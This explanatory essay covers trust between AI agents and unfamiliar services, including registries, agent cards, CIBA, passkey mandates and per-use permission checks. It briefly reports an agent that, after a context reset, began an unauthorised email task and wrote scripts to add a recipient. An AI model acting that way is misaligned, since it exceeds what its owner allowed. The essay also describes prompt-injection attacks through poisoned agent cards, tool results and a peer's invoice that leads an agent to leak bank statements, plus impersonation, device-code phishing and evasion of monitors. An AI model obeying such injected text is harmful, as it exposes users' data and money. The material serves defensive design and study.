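Some agents look for services by themselves. Suppose a woman asks her agent to get a parcel to Leeds by tomorrow morning and then boards a plane. The agent has no courier among its tools, so it searches a public registry and finds Quickhare Couriers, which neither of them has dealt with before.

South describes the difficulty as establishing trust on first contact. Quickhare has no existing relationship with the agent, the user has no basis for trusting Quickhare, and she can't answer questions until she lands. Unlike someone pairing headphones, who has them in her hand, she has nothing to look at, and she has no particular company in mind because any courier that delivers the parcel would do. Checking that the agent has reached the real Quickhare therefore gives her less assurance than usual, since the real Quickhare might be a fraud.

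Quickhare doesn't know the agent either. KYAPay, a proposal that South describes, gives an agent a token that combines verified identity details with payment information, so it can sign up with a new service and pay in one step. The token would help an honest courier, but it gives the user no evidence about the courier and sends her details to the company when she knows least about it.

### What a registry entry shows

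Model Context Protocol (2025) launched the MCP Registry, the official list of public MCP tool servers, as a preview in September 2025. Operators write their own entries. According to Model Context Protocol, each entry contains the server's unique name, and the registry also provides installation and configuration details in a standard form.

A server's name depends on how its operator logs in. A GitHub user called alice can publish servers whose names begin with `io.github.alice/`. The holder of example.com can publish servers whose names begin with `com.example`, after putting a public key in the domain's DNS records or in a file on its website and signing with the matching private key. Model Context Protocol now requires anyone publishing under an organisation's GitHub name to be an owner of the organisation, because ordinary members could otherwise publish or overwrite servers under that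 name.

This stops Charlie from publishing under Quickhare's domain unless he breaks into its DNS records or website. But he can buy a similar domain, such as one with "quickhare-delivery" in it, and pass the same check without cheating. The registry has good evidence that he controls that domain, but the agent's user still doesn't know whether he runs a real delivery service.

Moderation happens only after publication, when community members report bad entries and maintainers can remove them. Under the Model Context Protocol's moderation policy, users should assume little or no moderation, and maintainers don't remove servers for having security vulnerabilities. They mark removed servers "deleted" but normally leave the details available to client programs, so a client that ignores the mark can still find those servers. The 2025 announcement listed impersonation as a ground for removal.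 The policy doesn't mention it by name, although an impostor that steals data would presumably count as malware.

### Agent cards and their signatures

If Quickhare runs its own agent, the user's agent would probably contact it through A2A. Under A2A, Quickhare would publish an agent card, a file that describes its agent, at a fixed path on its domain. Clients can also get cards from a registry or from their own settings (Ghumare, 2026, *A2A v1.0*).

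According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, an agent card must include a name, a description, a list of skills and at least one web address where the agent accepts work. The company behind the agent, the login methods and signatures are optional. The A2A Project explains that a client uses the card to decide whether the other agent suits the task. The protocol defines skills only by names, tags and examples, so a model often has to judge whether Quickhare's "express delivery" covers delivery to Leeds by morning.

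Ghumare reports two attacks that the security company Palo Alto Networks has described. In one, Charlie copies a trusted card and changes only the web address. In the other, he hides instructions for the client's model in the card's descriptions and examples, much as in a poisoned tool description.

A signature lets a client detect changes to a card. The signer puts the card into a fixed form, as for a hash of a tool definition, and signs it. The client checks the signature with the signer's public key. A2A added a signature field in version 0.3, and version 1.0, which the project froze in March 2026, specified exactly how to produce and check signatures. According to the documentation for AG2, an agent framework, a signature stays with the card when a registry passes it on, whereas an encrypted web connection protects the card only in transit.

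According to the same documentation, the signature ties the card to a key that the client already trusts. On first contact, the client has no such key for Quickhare. The signature can include a web address for fetching one, but Charlie can copy Quickhare's card, insert his own web address, sign the result with his own key and include that key's address, and every check will succeed. A client could require the key to come from the same domain as the agent, which would prove control of the domain, much as the registry's check does. Ghumare treats a valid signature as proof that nobody changed the card, and leaves the client to decide separately whether to give work to the organisation behind the key.

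### When two providers use the same name

*Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) compares MCP and A2A with two less common protocols, Agora and the Agent Network Protocol (ANP). It finds that MCP clients choose servers by name and description, without cryptographic evidence, so a server can impersonate a known one by using a similar name. A2A has no global rule that keeps names unique, and agents in Agora name themselves. ANP did best because it ties each identifier to a key, but its agents still describe their own abilities and can claim ones they don't have.

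The team based these ratings on the protocols' designs, and some are now out of date. For example, the ratings describe A2A cards as unsigned, but some cards are now signed. The team also tested MCP by connecting a client to an honest payment server and a hostile one, whose payment tools had the same name, and counting how often a request meant for the honest server went to the hostile one.

| How the client chose | Condition | Went to the hostile server |
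|---|---|---|
| First match in the list | Honest server came first | 0 of 100 |
| First match in the list | Hostile server came first | 100 of 100 |
| Best match with the request | Honest description had the reassuring words | 0 of 100 |
| Best match with the request | Hostile description had the reassuring words | 100 of 100 |
| Best match, random choice in a tie | Identical descriptions | 52 of 100 |

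The figures of 0 and 100 are each a single result repeated, because those rules leave nothing to chance, and 52 is about what a coin toss would give. The team set the selection rules itself, so the numbers don't measure how often commercial products choose wrongly. In these tests, the order of the list and the wording of the descriptions decided the outcome. A hostile operator writes his own description and may be able to influence the order.

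An attacker can raise the odds that a client picks a hostile server above 50% by registering more copies. If a client chooses at random among one honest server and nine identical hostile ones, it picks a hostile one 90% of the time. The MCP Registry treats the same server under several names as spam, but the maintainers have to notice the copies first.

People mostly fall for names that look alike. According to Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski (2026), in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems*, agents may also fall for names that mean the same thing. A model might treat "Swift Rabbit Parcels" as equivalent to Quickhare, or even prefer it, although the two names are spelled differently.

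### A fingerprint from the page that named the service

Suppose Quickhare's registry entry includes a fingerprint of its key. The agent connects to the address in the entry, computes the fingerprint of the key it receives, and finds that it matches the one in the entry. This looks like out-of-band verification because the agent checked a key from the connection against a fingerprint from the registry.

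If Charlie wrote the entry, he put his own key's fingerprint in it, so the fingerprints still match. The match shows only that whoever wrote the entry knew which key the server would present. The check would catch someone who hijacks the connection but can't edit the entry, though ordinary web certificates already mostly cover that case. It can't catch the entry's author, the person the user has reason to worry about.

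Reading more pages doesn't necessarily help, because Charlie may also have written Quickhare's website and customer reviews. All of this text also passes through one model, so an instruction hidden in the agent card could lead the model to report a match that no program computed. Ordinary software should therefore make the comparison, using a source that Charlie can't write to and that the agent's owner or software trusted before the search began. OpenClaw's gateway has such a source for a second computer at home, since it already trusts that computer's SSH key, but an agent has nothing similar for a courier it has just found.

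A third party could vouch for an unknown service. Budzyn and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, which are statements that an issuer signs and an agent presents when needed. A couriers' trade association could sign one for Quickhare, and the user's agent would check the signature and whether the association had withdrawn the statement. The user would then depend on how carefully the association checks its members, but a few associations are easier to assess than thousands of couriers.

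### Why the agent shouldn't carry the user's answer

The agent can also ask the user, but it matters how her answer reaches other services. Suppose the agent asks in its chat window whether to use Quickhare, she types "fine", and the agent tells her calendar service that she has agreed to share her calendar. The calendar service has no other evidence that she agreed. A poisoned card may have led the model to leave the calendar out of its question, or to report an answer she never gave.

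As a partial safeguard, an A2A agent that needs a credential or a person's approval pauses the task in a state called AUTH_REQUIRED. If the client is working for another agent, it can pause its own task and pass the request up. The pause authorises nothing, and a credential supplied during one pause doesn't automatically cover later messages. Ghumare explains that credentials should travel outside this chain, because every agent in it could read them. The requesting agent should control the separate channel, so if that agent is Charlie's, the credential goes straight to him.

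South describes a similar extension for MCP in which the server sends the user to a web page in her own browser. She can log in or pay there without the client program seeing what she types. The server chooses the page, so she still has to work out whose page it is.

An agent can safely deliver an approval that it can't alter, such as a signature from the user's phone over the exact request. The danger is letting the model decide what the user sees and what the other side receives in reply.

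### Approval on the user's phone

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), a standard from the OpenID Foundation, sends the question around the agent. It would work like this:

1. The agent sends a request to a login server that already knows the user, with a short message describing what it wants to do.
2. The login server sends a notification to her phone.
3. She approves or refuses, and her phone returns the answer to the login server.
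4. The agent learns the result by checking periodically, by receiving a notice that a decision is ready or by receiving the full result directly.

The agent can do other work while it waits, so the user can respond to the request when she lands. South considers CIBA essential for first contact with unknown services. CIBA is an existing standard, but South argues for using it with agents based on its design and reports no trial.

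With CIBA, an agent can't forge the user's approval, because the approval goes directly from the user's phone to the login server. But the agent writes the message the user reads before approving, and if an attacker has misled the agent's model, that message may describe the attacker's request as an ordinary booking. The login server should add what it knows independently to the message, such as which data or payment the approval would release.

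Quickhare's login server also can't run this procedure on first contact, because it has no record of which phone is hers. The request has to go through a company she already uses, such as her bank or email provider. That company can confirm that she approves a payment to Quickhare, but it may know no more about Quickhare than she does.

### Codes that the user copies

The OAuth device flow is for programs that can't easily show a login page, such as an app on a television. The program displays a short code and a web address. The user opens the address on another device, logs in and types the code. The login server then gives the program access, and the program never sees the user's password.

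This method is in everyday use. The MCP Registry's publishing tool prints a code such as ABCD-1234 in the terminal, and the operator types it into a GitHub page.

Charlie can abuse the flow without breaking any part of it, through an attack called device-code phishing. He starts the publishing tool on his own computer, gets a code and sends it to Alice with a message that she must enter it to keep her account active. The page is GitHub's own, so neither checking the web address nor having a strong password protects her. When she enters the code, Charlie's tool gets access, and he can publish servers under `io.github.alice/`. As in method confusion, a person enters a genuine code in the wrong session. The login server can verify that someone started a login and that Alice approved it, but not that they were the same person.

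Charlie's message is more convincing when it comes through an agent that deals with unknown services. His fake courier service could reply that the user must confirm the parcel's collection by entering a code at a certain web address. The address leads to her email provider's real login page, and the code comes from a login that Charlie has just started there. The agent passes the message on, so she receives it from a program she trusts, about a parcel she really is sending.

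Login pages can name the program requesting access, and codes can expire quickly. Both help, though Charlie can request a fresh code when he needs it. Under a firmer rule, the agent's software would show the user only codes from logins it started itself and block any code that arrives in text from another service.

### Keys in hardware and signed mandates

*Agent Authenticator* (Ganesan, 2026) proposes a more thorough arrangement based on passkeys. A passkey is a key pair that works for only one website. The private key often stays in secure hardware, and the browser decides which site may use it, so a fake site can't trick the user into handing over the key. Agents can't use ordinary passkeys because each use requires a human gesture. Most agents use secrets that work for anyone who copies them. Ganesan cites an analysis of 5,205 open-source MCP servers in which 53% relied on fixed keys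 or personal access tokens and only 8.5% used OAuth.

In Ganesan's design, a separate program called the authenticator holds the agent's keys, and the model can't reach them. First contact with Quickhare would go like this:

1. The software that runs the agent connects to Quickhare and takes the domain from the live encrypted connection. The model can't supply or change it. Quickhare sends back a fresh random number.
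2. The authenticator creates a key pair for use with Quickhare alone. It also produces evidence of how well the hardware protects the private key.
3. The authenticator shows the user a draft mandate in plain language, on her phone if she is elsewhere. The mandate sets out which services the agent may use, what it may do there, which actions need fresh approval and when the permission ends.
4. She signs a hash of the mandate with her own passkey.
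5. Quickhare checks the evidence, her signature and the mandate, and stores the agent's public key.

Routine bookings then need no further approval. If an action does need approval, such as an expensive one, the authenticator sends a summary to her phone, and her signature covers only that action. The agent can pass work to a second agent only if the mandate allows this, and only with equal or narrower permissions.

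This improves on CIBA because the domain on her phone comes from the connection, regardless of the model's output. It also protects well on later contacts, because if a page sends the agent to Charlie's lookalike domain next month, the agent will have no key that works there. On first contact, however, the lookalike domain would appear in the draft mandate, and a user who has never heard of Quickhare couldn't tell that it was the wrong one.

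Ganesan hasn't built a full version or measured anything. He compared the design with five real incidents and, in his own judgement, it would have blocked three and contained two. The authenticator must also recognise which program is asking for a signature, which most desktop operating systems can't prove. A courier would also have to support the scheme, and small companies are unlikely to do so early.

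| Design | What the person does | Who describes the request to her | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIBA | Answers on her phone | The agent, through her login server | Published standard |
| Device flow | Copies a code between screens | Whoever sent the code, then the login page | In use |
| Agent Authenticator | Signs on her phone | The authenticator, with the domain from the live connection | Design only |

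### Approval fatigue

All three designs need the user's attention, and agents can use it up quickly. South gives the example of a marketing analyst who tells an agent to move an advertising budget to where it gets the most clicks. The agent may turn that one instruction into hundreds of calls within seconds. If someone's agents made 3,000 decisions a day and she took five seconds to approve each, she would spend more than four hours a day on approvals and would soon stop reading what she approved.

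How often users of coding agents accept requests is a poor measure of how carefully they review them. If one request in 1,000 is hostile, a perfect reviewer accepts 99.9% of requests, and someone who never reads them accepts 100%. A better study would plant hostile requests and count the refusals. The method confusion study did something similar for Bluetooth, and nearly all participants completed the attacker's pairings even though they saw only a few prompts. Fatigue can't explain that result, so asking less often won't be enough if the prompt is hard to understand. Ganesan acknowledges that user studies are still needed to find out whether people would read the authenticator's summaries carefully.

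Asking less often should still help. An agent system could ask the user only when it meets a new identity or when a known one wants wider permissions. Someone who sends 150 parcels a year through four couriers would then get four requests, plus a fifth if one of them wants access to her calendar. The system has to recognise each courier by its domain or key, not by its name. It should also ask again when a tool's definition changes.

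South also suggests letting software judge the risk, so that routine actions go through and unusual ones trigger a CIBA request. This is sensible for catching mistakes, but Charlie will try to make his requests look routine, so hard limits are more dependable. For example, a credential could be valid for a single booking, which caps the damage even if nobody withdraws it in time.

The user can also set limits before she leaves. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as South describes it, records her instruction as a signed Intent Mandate, for example next-day delivery to Leeds for at most £20. Normally she would approve the specific purchase by signing a second document, a Cart Mandate. If she has authorised the task in advance, the agent can produce the Cart Mandate for her, provided the purchase meets her conditions exactly. A fake courier could still take up to £20 and the parcel itself, which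 a payment limit doesn't protect.

### Letting an organisation answer in advance

A company can avoid most first contacts by keeping an allowlist, a list of services it has already checked. The MCP Registry's developers planned for this by letting companies run private registries that draw on the public one, and letting the makers of client programs run public marketplaces with their own criteria. If the woman on the plane is sending the parcel for her employer, her agent could search a private registry of three approved couriers and book one without asking her. Someone in the purchasing department would already have chosen those couriers, with more time and better information than she would have on her phone.

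An allowlist excludes unknown services, so an agent's search loses some of its usefulness. The agent won't consider a new courier with better prices until somebody adds it to the list. South wants an open system in which agents can deal with unfamiliar services, and warns against confining them to "pre-approved, walled gardens". For a company that sends parcels, a short list of couriers seems a minor limitation, and many companies already restrict their suppliers this way.

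For private users, the nearest equivalent to a purchasing department is a marketplace run by the maker of their agent, but they can't easily inspect its checks. If no courier in that marketplace delivers to Leeds overnight, a cautious agent would hold Quickhare's offer until the user lands and can look at it, and the parcel might arrive a day late.

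## Why trust in an agent is not a fixed link key

Suppose the woman on the plane lands, looks up Quickhare and approves it. Her agent stores the courier's key and can recognise the company from then on. Two Bluetooth devices would normally need no further check, because a link key stays valid until somebody deletes or replaces it. But an agent needs to keep checking, even if the first check was perfect.

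### What a link key proves

When two paired devices, such as a phone and headphones, reconnect, a correct answer to the phone's challenge shows that the other device holds the link key created at pairing. If the owner checked the pairing properly and nobody has copied the key since, that device is the same pair of headphones as before. But the key doesn't show how the headphones will behave, because headphones with malicious firmware can also answer the challenge correctly.

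Xu, Diao and colleagues (2019) point out in *BadBluetooth* that Bluetooth's defences prove the accessory's identity, encrypt its traffic and restrict the apps on the phone. These defences all depend on the accessory itself being trustworthy. The researchers showed that even a paired speaker, which seems able only to play sound, could start acting as a different kind of device.

### A speaker that turns into a keyboard

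Bluetooth divides an accessory's functions into profiles, each a standard interface for one job, such as playing music, typing or sharing an internet connection. On the Android versions in the study, pairing covered the whole device. The phone tried to connect to every profile that a paired accessory advertised, and it did not notify the owner if the accessory later advertised a new one.

The attack needs an accessory with altered firmware and a malicious app on the phone. The app requires only the basic Bluetooth permissions, which Android granted without asking the owner. It then goes like this:

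1. The app waits until the phone's screen is off.
2. If the accessory isn't paired yet, the app starts the pairing. The accessory declares neither input nor output, so the devices use Just Works. Android showed no prompt when the phone itself started such a pairing.
3. The accessory, which looks like a speaker in the phone's menu, adds the profile for keyboards and mice. The app connects to it.
4. The accessory types and clicks as the owner could. It can take screenshots, give the app more permissions and install other apps.
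5. It removes the profile again.

With the networking profile, the accessory could receive the phone's internet traffic, because Android preferred a working Bluetooth connection to Wi-Fi or mobile data. With the headset profile, it could make and answer calls. Xu and colleagues used a Raspberry Pi 2 as the accessory and tried the attacks on seven combinations of phone and Android version (5.1 to 8.1). The keyboard attack worked on all seven, though a PIN lock stopped much of what it could do. These attacks are also harder to carry out than WhisperPair, because they require both the app and the altered accessory, while a WhisperPair attacker only needs to be in range.

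Their repair, Profile Binding, shows the owner a list of the accessory's functions at pairing and stores her choices. The phone then refuses any profile she didn't select. Profile Binding stopped all the attacks in their tests and added less than a quarter of a millisecond to each connection. OpenClaw applies the same idea with its separate approval for a node's functions.

Accessories and agents therefore differ only in degree here, since both can gain functions after the owner has accepted them. But Profile Binding doesn't control how an accessory uses a function the owner approved, so an approved keyboard can still type anything. Most keyboards type only what their owner presses, whereas an agent is meant to decide for itself how to use its functions.

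### Hostile text from an honest peer

Suppose a shop owner's agent works with her accountant's agent. The shop owner and the accountant compared key fingerprints by telephone, so nobody is secretly relaying messages between the agents. The accountant's agent then reads an invoice from Charlie that contains a hidden instruction to send the shop's latest bank statement to a "new auditor". The accountant's agent includes the instruction in its summary, and the shop's agent sends the statement.

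The accountant and the company that made the software are both honest. The message did come from the accountant's agent, and it arrived encrypted, authenticated and unaltered, carrying Charlie's instruction.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Attestation is All You Need*, describe the same problem at supercomputing centres and call it the hijacked authorised agent. An attacker plants text in a shared data file, and a scientist's agent reads it. The agent has the scientist's login and is allowed to open all of the scientist's projects, so the usual checks succeed. The centre has to allow the agent's encrypted requests to its language model, so the agent can send data out in those requests.

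Models do follow instructions in hostile text, although how often depends on the model and the setting. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) describes MCPTox, a benchmark of 1,312 malicious test cases built around 45 real MCP servers and their 353 tools. OpenAI's o1-mini fell for 72.8% of the attacks. That model dates from 2024, and newer ones may resist better. The hostile text in the benchmark came from tools. Messages from peer agents also reach the model as text, but a model may give them more or less weight than tool descriptions, so the 72.8% can't be used as the success rate for attacks between agents.

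A test by the security company Varonis shows how an outsider can get an agent to misuse its valid access. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, a Varonis researcher gave an OpenClaw agent a Gmail inbox with made-up passwords and customer records, then ran four phishing simulations on it. The agent leaked mock cloud keys and customer data, even though its own key would still have passed a check.

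Bluetooth has a faint parallel. Xu and colleagues found that Google's voice assistant accepted commands from a headset even when the phone was locked. Even an uncompromised headset could presumably pass on a stranger's command, since its microphone picks up any voice nearby. But a headset passes on sound from only a few metres around it, while an agent may read hundreds of documents a day from people its owner has never met.

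### Authority passed along a chain

A link key joins two devices, but an agent's task may pass through several other agents. The shop owner asks her agent to arrange a delivery, it gives the job to a logistics agent, and that agent delegates the payment to a third. Each pair can authenticate perfectly, but the payment agent still receives only the logistics agent's request to send £400 to a certain account, with no direct evidence of what the shop owner requested.

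Budzyn and colleagues warn that repeated delegation without verification gradually reduces certainty that the agents are still working on the user's problem. This can happen without an attacker. In one example, an agent misunderstands a harmless request and passes an unsafe action to another agent with greater privileges. The second agent is authorized to carry out the action and has received a valid request from the first agent.

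The payment agent could refuse to pay £400 if the shop owner's signed request, with a limit of £30, were passed along the chain, much like an Intent Mandate. Budzyn and colleagues propose signed messages that keep their contents intact over several steps, and permissions that last for only one task. A signature can prove that the shop owner set the £30 limit, but a person or, often, a model must still judge whether a particular £25 payment serves her purpose.

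### The same credential after a change

Headphones can receive new firmware and keep their link key, so this difference is again partly one of degree. But an agent can change in more ways while keeping the same key, and some of these changes happen during ordinary work. Its operator can replace the model or rewrite its instructions. Its memory can also change whenever it reads something. Acharya and Gupta list memory poisoning among the attacks on MCP-based agents. In this attack, a tool returns false information, which the agent stores and carries into later sessions.

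An agent can also lose track of its task even when its software has not changed. In *AI Agent Context Resets Need Fresh Permission Checks*, Zava (2026) quotes OpenAI's report of 17 October 2026 on one of its own agents. After its context (the text a model works from) was reset, the agent began an unrelated malicious email task. It wrote scripts to add an unauthorised recipient to an outgoing message but never ran them.

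Zava recommends treating the next step after such a reset as a new session, in which the surrounding system reloads the task and its permissions before the agent may use a tool. The same should apply when software summarizes a long conversation, because the summary may leave out a restriction. The system needs to keep its copy of the task somewhere the model can't edit, or it may reload an error the model introduced.

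### Fifty tools for a year

Most people pair a Bluetooth device a few times a year, and an attacker has to be nearby. Agents can use services anywhere in the world, many times an hour. Acharya and Gupta cite a count of 177,436 public MCP tools between November 2024 and February 2026. The share that could change something, such as a file or a booking, rose from 27% to 65% over that period, so a bad tool can increasingly do more than give a wrong answer.

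A small chance of trouble in each tool adds up. The following numbers are invented. Suppose an agent uses 50 tools, and somebody has verified the identity of each one correctly over a second channel. Each tool has a 1% chance per month of turning hostile, independently of the others. The agent gets through a year without a hostile tool only if all 50 stay honest in all 12 months, so the chance of at least one is

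$$1 - 0.99^{50 \times 12} = 1 - 0.99^{600} \approx 0.998$$

or about 99.8%. The chance is already 39% in the first month, and by the end of the year between five and six of the tools will have turned hostile on average. A person with three accessories and the same monthly risk would have a 30% chance of at least one bad accessory in a year.

The result depends heavily on the invented 1%. At 0.1% a month, the chance for 50 tools falls to about 45%. Real tools also aren't independent. If one company runs ten of them, they will probably turn harmful at the same time, which makes trouble less likely in any given month but more severe when it happens.

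Verifying the tools' keys doesn't lower these figures, since every tool in the example was genuine at the start. Later checks can reduce how long the agent keeps using a tool that has turned hostile, and how much damage the tool does in that time, but they can't stop it from turning hostile.

### A condition for each use

An agent's software can treat acceptance as a condition that it evaluates every time it uses a tool or acts on a peer's request. For a request $r$ at time $t$:

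$$\text{Accept}(r,t) = K(r,t) \land D(r,t) \land S(r,t) \land A(r,t)$$

The symbol $\land$ means "and", so one false condition is enough for a refusal. $K$ is true if the other side proves it holds a valid key. $D$ is true if the other side's definition hasn't changed since approval, which the software can test by hash pinning. $S$ is true if the request is within the permitted scope, and $A$ is true if nobody has revoked the approval.

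A link key answers only $K$. Out-of-band verification helps with some of the other terms, but mostly at the beginning:

| Term | What a second channel can provide | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| $K$, valid key | Evidence that the key belongs to the right party | Later theft of the key |
| $D$, unchanged definition | A trustworthy copy of the approved definition | Changes in behaviour behind the definition |
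| $S$, request within scope | The owner's own statement of the limits | Harmful requests inside those limits |
| $A$, approval not revoked | Prompt, genuine notice of a revocation | Trouble that nobody has noticed yet |

For $D$, the software should compare a definition with the version the owner approved most recently. If it accepted any version the owner had ever approved, it would be open to the rollback attack that Acharya and Gupta describe, in which a server returns to an older version with a known weakness.

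Checking requests one at a time may not be enough for the scope $S$. A tool that reads files and a tool that sends emails can together send a private file to a stranger, even if each stays within its permissions. The scope therefore has to cover where data may go as well as which tools the agent may call.

For $A$, short-lived certificates help, but they don't cut off a revoked agent immediately. In one arrangement that Budzyn and colleagues describe, an agent whose identity has been revoked can't renew its certificate, so new connections fail once the current certificate expires. If a certificate lasts an hour, a revoked agent may still be able to connect for most of an hour. To cut it off at once, the other side has to look up its status while checking the certificate.

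None of the four terms covers injected text. In the shop example, the accountant's agent has the right key, its definition is unchanged, the shop's agent is allowed to email bank statements, and both approvals are in force. The hostile instruction is in the message's content, which the terms don't cover. A second channel can't help either, because phoning the accountant to compare fingerprints again would only confirm that the message came from his agent.

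A narrower scope could still have prevented the loss. If the shop's agent could send statements only to the accountant and the bank, sending one to the "new auditor" would make $S$ false, and the software would refuse without detecting the injection. But if Charlie's text asked only for a wrong figure in the accounts, the request could fall within any reasonable scope.

### Permissions during long-running work

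Evaluating a condition correctly at each use is hard, and OpenClaw has had bugs in several of the condition's terms. GitLab describes a list of permitted Telegram users that could match on a username, which someone else can later take over, instead of the fixed account number. *Multiple vulnerabilities in OpenClaw* (Cybersecurity Help, 2026) describes another flaw, which let a privileged user permanently approve a harmless command inside a wrapper and later run different commands inside the same wrapper.

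Revocation also failed. GCVE (2026) reports that before version 2026.3.31, replacing a device's token left its existing connections open, so an attacker using a stolen token could stay connected. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-53830* (2026), old secrets for incoming Slack and Zalo messages still worked after a reload that should have retired them.

The later audit by Trail of Bits found related problems. It was part of a programme with OpenAI. Trail of Bits reports in *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) that the programme found hundreds of bugs across 19 open-source projects in its first week. The auditors used AI to search OpenClaw's code and then reviewed the findings themselves. ClawBeat's machine-written summary of the OpenClaw project's own account lists two of the 24 confirmed vulnerabilities as high severity, 16 as medium and six as low.

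Several kinds of fault recurred. Permissions didn't always carry over correctly when a request had several steps. The software sometimes used more than one internal name for the same thing, and sometimes checked one resource or action and then used another. The project also concluded that long-running agents need permission checks while they work, so that revoking a permission affects tasks already in progress.

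Suppose the shop's agent starts a six-hour job at nine in the morning, sorting a year of invoices. At ten, the owner ends her contract with the accountant and removes his agent's access. If the software checked permission only at the start, it would keep sharing invoices with him until three in the afternoon. A Bluetooth headset unpaired during a song should disconnect at once, but an agent may have handed work to other agents and issued credentials to them, and the revocation has to reach all of these.

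The OpenClaw project says that versions 2026.8.1 and 2026.7.33 repair everything that needed action. Its release notes also list a ledger of standing approvals, with a way to revoke them and set their terms. The ledger is useful because owners can't revoke approvals they have forgotten. The audit's results come from the project itself, which has an interest in making the repairs look good but had little reason to invent the faults.

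### What attestation can show

A peer could also offer evidence about its software. In remote attestation, a protected part of a computer hashes the software the machine has loaded and signs the hash with a key the software can't read. The other side checks the signature and compares the hash with that of a version it accepts. For an agent, the hash could cover the program, the model file and the operator's fixed instructions.

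Attestation would reveal changes that an ordinary key doesn't. If the accountant's firm replaced its agent's model with a cheaper one, the key would still be valid, but the attested hash would differ. However, many agents reach their model over the internet, and attestation of the agent's own computer doesn't cover a model running elsewhere. The model's provider would have to attest to it separately.

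A matching hash also doesn't show that the software is safe. A computer running the malicious version of postmark-mcp could have proved that it was running version 1.0.16. The hash covers only what was loaded, so it misses text injected afterwards. The accountant's agent could attest to the right program and model a second after reading Charlie's invoice. Including the agent's conversations and memory in the hash wouldn't help much, because they change with every message and there would be no approved value to compare them with.

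Li and colleagues therefore measure what an agent does. Their system, AEGIS, runs on supercomputers and gives each agent a profile that limits which files it may open, which internet addresses it may contact, which tools it may use and how much data it may send. Software on each machine observes the agent's requests to the operating system and sends signed reports to a central verifier. The system slows the agent down for a minor breach, and ends the job and revokes the agent's credentials for a critical one.

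AEGIS also looks for agents working together. If one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards, the verifier raises an alert, since two hijacked agents could use the file to pass data between projects. This would cause false alerts in an office where agents are supposed to share files, so the profile has to state which exchanges are normal.

In the researchers' tests, AEGIS detected all four types of attack, typically in under a second, and raised no false alarms on harmless jobs. Its rules about permitted behaviour caught 75% of attacks by themselves. A second layer that recognises known patterns of injected text caught the rest, but an attacker can try to evade it by rewording the text. The 75% is therefore the better guide to how AEGIS would handle an unfamiliar attack, though it too comes from attacks the researchers designed themselves.

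Behavioural attestation enforces $S$ continuously. It can catch the shop's agent contacting an address outside its profile, but it would let through a bank statement sent to a permitted address for a bad reason. It also works best where one organisation controls the machines. The shop owner can't install monitoring software on her accountant's computers, so she would have to rely on his firm's reports.

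### If the first identity was false

An impostor accepted at first contact can pass all of these later checks. Suppose Charlie intercepts the first contact with Quickhare, and the woman's agent stores his key as the courier's. He then passes at every later use, because he holds the key, his definition hasn't changed, he asks only for what a courier needs, and nobody has revoked an approval that everyone believes went to Quickhare. Checking at each use therefore seems worthless without a sound first check.

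The objection is right about identity, as it is for trust on first use in general. Budzyn and colleagues point out that both parties must authenticate while they establish the key to prevent a man-in-the-middle attack. Ordinary web connections usually authenticate only the server, and the client then identifies itself with a token that a thief could reuse. For agents, they recommend mutual TLS, a form of the web's encryption in which both sides present certificates. Agents still need a trustworthy way to decide which certificates to accept, so first contact must still be verified.

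"Worthless" goes too far, though, because some terms don't depend on the first identity being correct. The limits in $S$ apply to Charlie as much as to Quickhare, so he still can't get the woman's calendar or bank statements.

The first check deserves the most effort where one mistake would be expensive, such as a large payment to a new supplier. For a cheap service that an agent will use every day for years, limits and later checks matter more, because the service has far more time to change. If an identity turns out to be false, revoking its key isn't enough. The agent's software also has to withdraw any credentials it gave the impostor, stop the tasks it delegated to the impostor and remove what the impostor put into its memory.
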